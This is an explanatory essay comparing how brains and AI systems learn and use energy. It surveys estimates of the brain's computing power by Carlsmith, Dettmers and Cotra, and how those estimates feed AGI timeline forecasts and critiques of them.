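Brains appear to learn from far less data than AI systems do. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a leading language model trains on tens of trillions of word-pieces, more than 100,000 times as many. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, reached the top league only after playing against itself for the equivalent of more than 13,000 years.

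Part of this gap comes from an unfair comparison, because people already know a lot when they start a new task. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple platform game so that players could no longer recognise a ladder or a ledge on sight. The time needed to finish rose from under two minutes to more than 20. A trained language model can also learn quickly, and often picks up a new notation from a single example in its instructions.

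Network size explains less than one might expect. In the formula from DeepMind, the size term and the data term are about equal when engineers divide their computing power in the best way. An infinitely large network would have no size term, so its data term could double without raising the error. With β at about 0.37, that requires only 2^(1/0.37) ≈ 6.5 times less data, which is tiny beside a factor of 100,000. (The formula describes current training methods, and the brain may use a better one.)

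Two other improvements came from engineering and required no discovery about the brain. EfficientZero V2 learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan. After about two hours of play per game, its median score across a set of Atari games was above the human baseline, although it still did badly on some games where rewards are rare. In 2026, Lee and colleagues found that a language model learned from text about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast if it was first trained on abstract patterns moving across a grid.

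Such methods may not be enough. Byrnes points out that nobody has an algorithm that could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours. He also doubts that the amount of data from their senses explains how quickly children learn, since people born deaf and blind receive far less of it and are about as intelligent. If the brain has a better learning algorithm, engineers might find it sooner by studying brains, though they would not need to understand every detail of the cells.

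Continual learning is a clearer weakness. People learn on the job, but a language model's weights usually stay the same while people use it. Further training on new tasks could damage the weights that older skills depend on. In 2017, DeepMind researchers reduced this problem with an idea from neuroscience. Brains seem to protect synapses that hold useful memories, so the researchers made the weights that mattered most for old tasks harder to change. Engineers can also leave the weights alone and let a model keep notes. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that performance depends heavily on what a model can carry forward. No one yet knows whether notes could replace years of experience in a job.

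The physical skills that Zador's group had in mind matter less for AGI, which is usually defined by cognitive work. An AGI could run a company without being able to set out chess pieces. Machines have some physical skills, and by mid-2026 Waymo's cars had driven about 200 million miles without a human driver. Hardware may be part of what limits such machines. The computer in a recent Tesla has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at four bits each, while a human brain has more than 3,000 times as many synapses. This comparison is rough because a synapse is not equivalent to a weight, but building a bigger computer would not require any new biology.

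The brain's advantage is easiest to measure in energy. The brain uses about 20 watts, or 3.5 megawatt-hours over 20 years. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough to power about 285 brains for 20 years. Zador and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how rarely neurons fire, since firing uses most of their signalling energy. Engineers already know this and have built chips that communicate in spikes, but in 2022 these chips were hard to train and much less useful than ordinary ones.

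A company can copy a trained model, so it pays for the training only once. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computing for each of OpenAI's mathematical results cost between $100 and $1,000, much less than a mathematician's salary for the months such a problem might take. Better energy efficiency would make AGI cheaper to run and easier to put in a robot, but a machine that used far more power than a brain could still be an AGI.

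## Estimates of the brain's computing power and forecasts of AGI

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody knows how much computing it does. The computation reading of the worm argument is that neurons are so complex that matching a brain would take far more computing power than forecasters assume, so AGI is further off than they think. Several forecasters have published their estimates of the computing power needed, usually in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs each second.

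### Four ways to put a number on the brain

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the most thorough estimate. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive.

He asked how many FLOP/s would be *enough* to do any cognitive task that a brain can do, given the right software. He compared this to planning a brick bridge with only one existing bridge to study. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

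Carlsmith's own summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), gives the results of four methods:

| Method | How it works | FLOP/s for a whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Count the signals between neurons and allow some operations for each | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional | Find a program that does the job of one part of the brain, and scale up | 10^12 to 10^20 from the retina; 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 from the visual cortex |
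| Limit | Divide the brain's power by the least energy that physics allows per operation | At most about 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication | Compare how fast brains and computers move information around | 10^14 or less, or 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith trusts the mechanistic method most. A human brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and its energy supply suggests that each receives only 0.1 to 1 spikes per second on average. Multiplying these gives 10^13 to 10^15 arriving spikes per second. In the simplest model, a spike adds a number to the next neuron's voltage, which takes one floating-point operation. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations per spike to cover more complicated synapses and learning, which gives up to 10^17 operations per second (FLOP/s). He also estimates the computation needed to determine whether each neuron fires. Solving the Hodgkin-Huxley equations for a neuron modeled as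 a single point takes about a million FLOP/s, so doing this for all 10^11 neurons also takes about 10^17 FLOP/s.

The functional method needs more guesswork, and Carlsmith calls some of his inputs "very made-up". One image-recognition network uses about 10^9 operations per picture, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten pictures a second. His middle estimate assumes that recognizing images as well as humans do would take 100 times as much, and that the brain devotes between 0.01% and 0.1% of its capacity to this task. That gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

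The limit method relies on Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, so even an ideal computer running on 20 watts could perform only about 7 × 10^21 operations a second. Matching a brain could take more operations than this, because the brain might compute in a way that erases very few bits, but several of the experts were confident that it takes far fewer.

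Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. A single Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022, performs about 10^15 low-precision operations a second. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, computing speed does not prevent people from running an AGI, although they would also need enough memory and, above all, the software.

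### How cell biology widens the range

Carlsmith thinks dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about when a neuron fires. Beniaguev and colleagues trained a network to imitate one cortical neuron, and it uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. If every neuron in the brain needed such a network, the total would be 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, two million times Carlsmith's best guess.

He doubts that the true figure is so high, partly because the size of that network is only an upper bound. Branching also need not cost much in itself. Suppose a simple neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies a function that takes ten operations, for a total of 1,010. If ten branches each add up 100 inputs and apply a function of their own before the cell body combines the results, the total is:

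10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 operations

The branches add only 11% to the computation if the computer updates everything equally often. But Carlsmith's main estimate counts operations for a synapse only when a spike arrives, about once a second at most. If a model also had to update 100 or 1,000 branches every millisecond, it could need 100 or 1,000 times as much computation. Updating every synapse each millisecond would take 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, even at one operation per update.

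Glia, the brain's other cells, probably make less difference. The brain has about as many glia as neurons, so including them would roughly double the total if each needed as much computation as a neuron. Glia also use much less energy. According to one estimate that Carlsmith cites, a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much as a neuron.

He expects neuropeptides to add little because they spread slowly, they reach whole groups of cells, and neurons release them rarely, perhaps one packet for every 400 spikes. Randi and colleagues have since weakened the argument from speed by finding that some signals in the worm that appeared to travel outside the wiring took less than a second. The other two points still hold. A computer needs fewer operations to calculate one message to a thousand cells than a thousand separate messages.

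Signalling inside cells is harder to put a limit on, particularly where it affects learning. Synapses contain complex molecular machinery that researchers cannot easily observe at work. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to Carlsmith that the brain might learn by adjusting its ion channels as well as its synapses. Because the brain has far more channels than synapses, an estimate based on channels would be higher.

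Stephen Larson of OpenWorm told Carlsmith that a successful simulation of a simple nervous system would let researchers remove details in a principled way and see how much complexity the system needs. The worm simulation is still unfinished, so they have to guess which details matter. Carlsmith takes this as a reason to distrust all estimates of the brain's computing power, including his own.

The estimates could also be too high. Carlsmith applies the mechanistic method to a computer chip with 2 × 10^10 transistors that ticks 10^9 times a second. Someone who did not know how the chip worked might count one operation per transistor per tick and conclude that matching it would take 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. The method may similarly overestimate the computation that neurons perform. In some recordings, about ten variables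 can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of cells, perhaps because the brain uses many unreliable neurons to represent the same thing.

### A neuron as a deep network

In *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I* (2015), Tim Dettmers, an AI researcher known for making neural networks run on less memory, estimated the brain's computing power at about 10^21 FLOP/s. He argued from this figure that a technological singularity was unlikely this century. He also argued that a single neuron resembles a whole convolutional network, with local spikes in the dendrites doing roughly what the pooling layers do.

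He then estimated how large a filter each type of neuron applies to its inputs. For the small granule cells of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, he multiplied three branches by four dendrites by five time steps to get 60 values. For the cerebellum's much larger Purkinje cells, he used 10 × 1,000 × 5, or 50,000. He called the result a lower bound because it left out glia, gene regulation and much else.

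The fastest supercomputer of the time managed about 5.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s on a benchmark meant to reflect practical work. It would take 21 doublings to get from there to his figure for the brain. Dettmers gave three dates, depending on how fast computers improved:

- 2037 at the fastest rate he considered, a doubling about once a year
- 2053 with a doubling every 1.8 years, the average for the previous 60 years
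- 2078 with a doubling every three years, the rate at which the links between processors were improving

He thought that dates after 2080 were more realistic, and told a reader that AGI would take at least a century.

Dettmers's estimate of 10^21 FLOP/s is not really a lower bound on the computation needed for intelligence. He acknowledged that brain simulations reproduce neurons' activity with much less computation. He chose convolution, which requires more, because a network that uses it can learn. In his model, the cerebellum does almost all of the brain's computing. Carlsmith mentions reports of people born without a cerebellum whose intelligence was only mildly affected, although others have severe impairments. If those reports are right, most of the computation in Dettmers's estimate cannot be essential to general intelligence.

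*Comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, rejects 10^21 FLOP/s as the minimum for running the brain's algorithms. In December 2025 its author added a note that withdrew many details of the opening section but expressed more confidence than ever in the main argument. A reader commented under the same reply on LessWrong that Dettmers's analysis would be much more reasonable if it were about emulating a brain instead of building AGI.

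Computers have also improved faster than Dettmers expected, at least in theoretical speed. A million H100s would perform about 10^21 low-precision operations a second, and AI companies are building data centres of roughly that size. These data centres would score lower on his own measure, which takes into account the time a computer spends moving data.

### From the brain to a date

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used his work in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is not quite the same as AGI, but the calculation would be similar. In simplified form, it has four steps:

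1. *Running the system.* Carlsmith's best guess for the brain is 10^15 FLOP/s. Cotra assumed that an artificial system would be less efficient and need about 10^16.
2. *Training it.* A network of that size might need about 10^14 training examples. The cost of each depends on its "horizon", which is how long the system has to act before it can tell whether it did well. With a horizon of one second, training takes 10^16 × 10^14 × 1 = 10^30 operations. With a horizon of 1,000 seconds it takes 10^33, and with a million seconds, or about 12 days, 10^36.
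3. *Paying for it.* Cotra projected how quickly chips would get cheaper, how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed, and how much more companies would spend.
4. *Finding the date.* She worked out when someone could first afford the training.

She also considered other biological anchors for the second step. One was the computation a brain does while a person grows up, which is about 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or 10^24 operations before any allowance for inefficiency. Another was all the computation nervous systems did during evolution, which she put at about 10^41 operations. She gave each anchor a probability and combined them, which produced a median date of about 2050.

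In 2022 Cotra brought her median forecast forward to about 2040. She thought that AI might transform the world once it could automate AI research, and that engineers might be able to train it to do so on tasks with fairly short horizons. These judgements about AI and the economy did not depend on a new discovery about neurons.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the early 2000s, rejected forecasts of AGI based on the brain's computing power in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that brains and AI systems use computing power so differently that knowing how much one uses helps very little in estimating how much the other needs. A brain uses 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. The amount of computation needed also depends on how much the designers know,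 since a better algorithm can do the same job with far less. Yudkowsky noted that the roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar comparison in 1988 and expected computers to match people by about 2010.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors were meant to put rough bounds on the date rather than pinpoint it. This is a fair defence of using brain estimates modestly. Evolution found a design that works with the brain's computing power, so it is reasonable to treat that amount as roughly enough. But the estimates don't show how engineers could find such a design, or whether they could manage with less computing power.

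Yudkowsky thought Cotra's dates were probably too late, so he disagreed with people who think AGI is far off. His objection is also a problem for the computation reading, because if the brain is a poor guide to what an artificial design needs, then learning that neurons are more complex than expected is only a weak reason to expect AGI later.

### What an error in the brain estimate costs

Suppose Yudkowsky is wrong and the brain estimate does matter. A mistake in it still moves the date less than one might expect, because the computing power used to train the largest models grows exponentially:

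delay in years = log(size of the error) / log(growth per year)

If AGI requires 10,000 times more training compute than forecasters thought, and training compute grows 4.5 times a year, the delay is about 6.1 years. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about five times a year since 2020, which reduces the delay to 5.7 years. At that rate, even the factor of two million from the network that imitates a cortical neuron adds only about nine years.

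This calculation assumes that the computation needed for training rises in proportion to the brain estimate. In Cotra's model it rises faster, because a larger network also needs more examples. If the number of examples grows as the network's size to the power of 0.8, roughly as she assumed, a network 10,000 times larger takes 10,000^1.8, or about 16 million, times as much computation to train.

| Growth in training compute | Delay if training costs rise in proportion | Delay if larger networks also need more examples |
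|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year | 5.7 years | 10.3 years |
| 4.5 times a year | 6.1 years | 11.0 years |
| 2 times a year | 13.3 years | 23.9 years |
| 1.5 times a year | 22.7 years | 40.9 years |

Training compute also has to keep growing for the whole period, which is a strong assumption. A training run that costs $500 million would cost $5 trillion at 10,000 times the size if chips got no cheaper. Better algorithms, however, would shorten the delay. If they halved the computation needed every year while training compute grew fivefold, the combined gain would be tenfold a year, and an error of 10,000 times would mean a delay of four years.

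So even a very large mistake about neurons might delay AGI by only years or a few decades, depending mostly on how long companies can keep increasing their spending and how fast chips improve. If engineers can build AGI with less computation than a brain uses, the mistake might cause no delay.

### What current forecasts rest on

Recent forecasters have mostly stopped using the brain as a starting point, because they can now measure AI systems directly. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay predicting rapid progress. According to *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI*, a critical account in Nautilus, he based his case on larger computing clusters and better algorithms, and thought neither was close to its limit.

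Other forecasters extrapolate from the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In 2025 the evaluation group METR timed skilled people on software tasks and then found the task length at which each AI model succeeded half the time. For the best model at the start of that year, this was about an hour. The length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and more recently about every four. Reaching a month of full-time work, or about 167 hours, would take 7.4 more doublings, which is about four years and four months at the slower rate and two and a half years at the faster one. Success on well-defined software tasks is not the same as doing a whole job, so this is at best a forecast of part of AGI.

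*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, combined this trend with estimates of how much AI would speed up AI research itself. Forecasters also use benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics, programming and unfamiliar games. A few models still use a number from biology. For example, the training requirement in Tom Davidson's 2023 model of how quickly AI might improve came partly from Cotra's work. But none of these forecasts depends on a milestone in neuroscience, such as a validated emulation of the worm or a theory of the cortex.

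The same is true of two prominent forecasts from late 2026. *"It's Soon"*, published in The Free Press Journal in October, reported that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he has proposed is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Passing this test would be much harder than matching a typical person's abilities.

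Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, uses a less demanding standard, "Minimal AGI", which he defines as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* reports that on 25 November he put the chance of this before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%. Hassabis has a doctorate in neuroscience and Legg did research at a neuroscience institute, but neither made his forecast conditional on a discovery about the brain. Both also have a commercial interest in AI's success, which is a reason for caution about their dates.

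Dettmers remains a sceptic, but his main argument is now about hardware. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers (2025) asks readers to consider computation as a physical process. In a passage that *Quoting Tim Dettmers* (2025) reproduces, he complains that most people who think about AGI treat scaling and better hardware as abstract philosophical ideas. In a podcast debate, *The End of GPU Scaling?*, he argued that the graphics processors used for AI will not improve meaningfully, that returns are diminishing, and that moving data to and from memory is a serious constraint. He also wrote, in an undated forum comment, that silicon will never match the brain's density of computation, because such a chip would overheat and be impossible to manufacture.

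Moving data and diminishing returns are both constraints, and the first has also limited brain simulations. In DeepMind's formula for training error, with both exponents at roughly 0.36, halving the part of the error that training can remove takes about 50 times as much computation. But a small reduction in error can bring a large gain in ability, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply within months of its launch. The brain's density matters less, because an AGI's hardware can fill a warehouse. Dettmers's opponent in the debate, Dan Fu of the AI company Together AI, replied that engineers still leave much of the capacity of existing chips unused.

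If Dettmers is right about chips, training compute will grow more slowly, and uncertainty about neurons will matter more in forecasts based on the brain. If compute grew by a factor of 1.5 a year, a 10,000-fold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power would shift such a forecast by at least 23 years, instead of about six.
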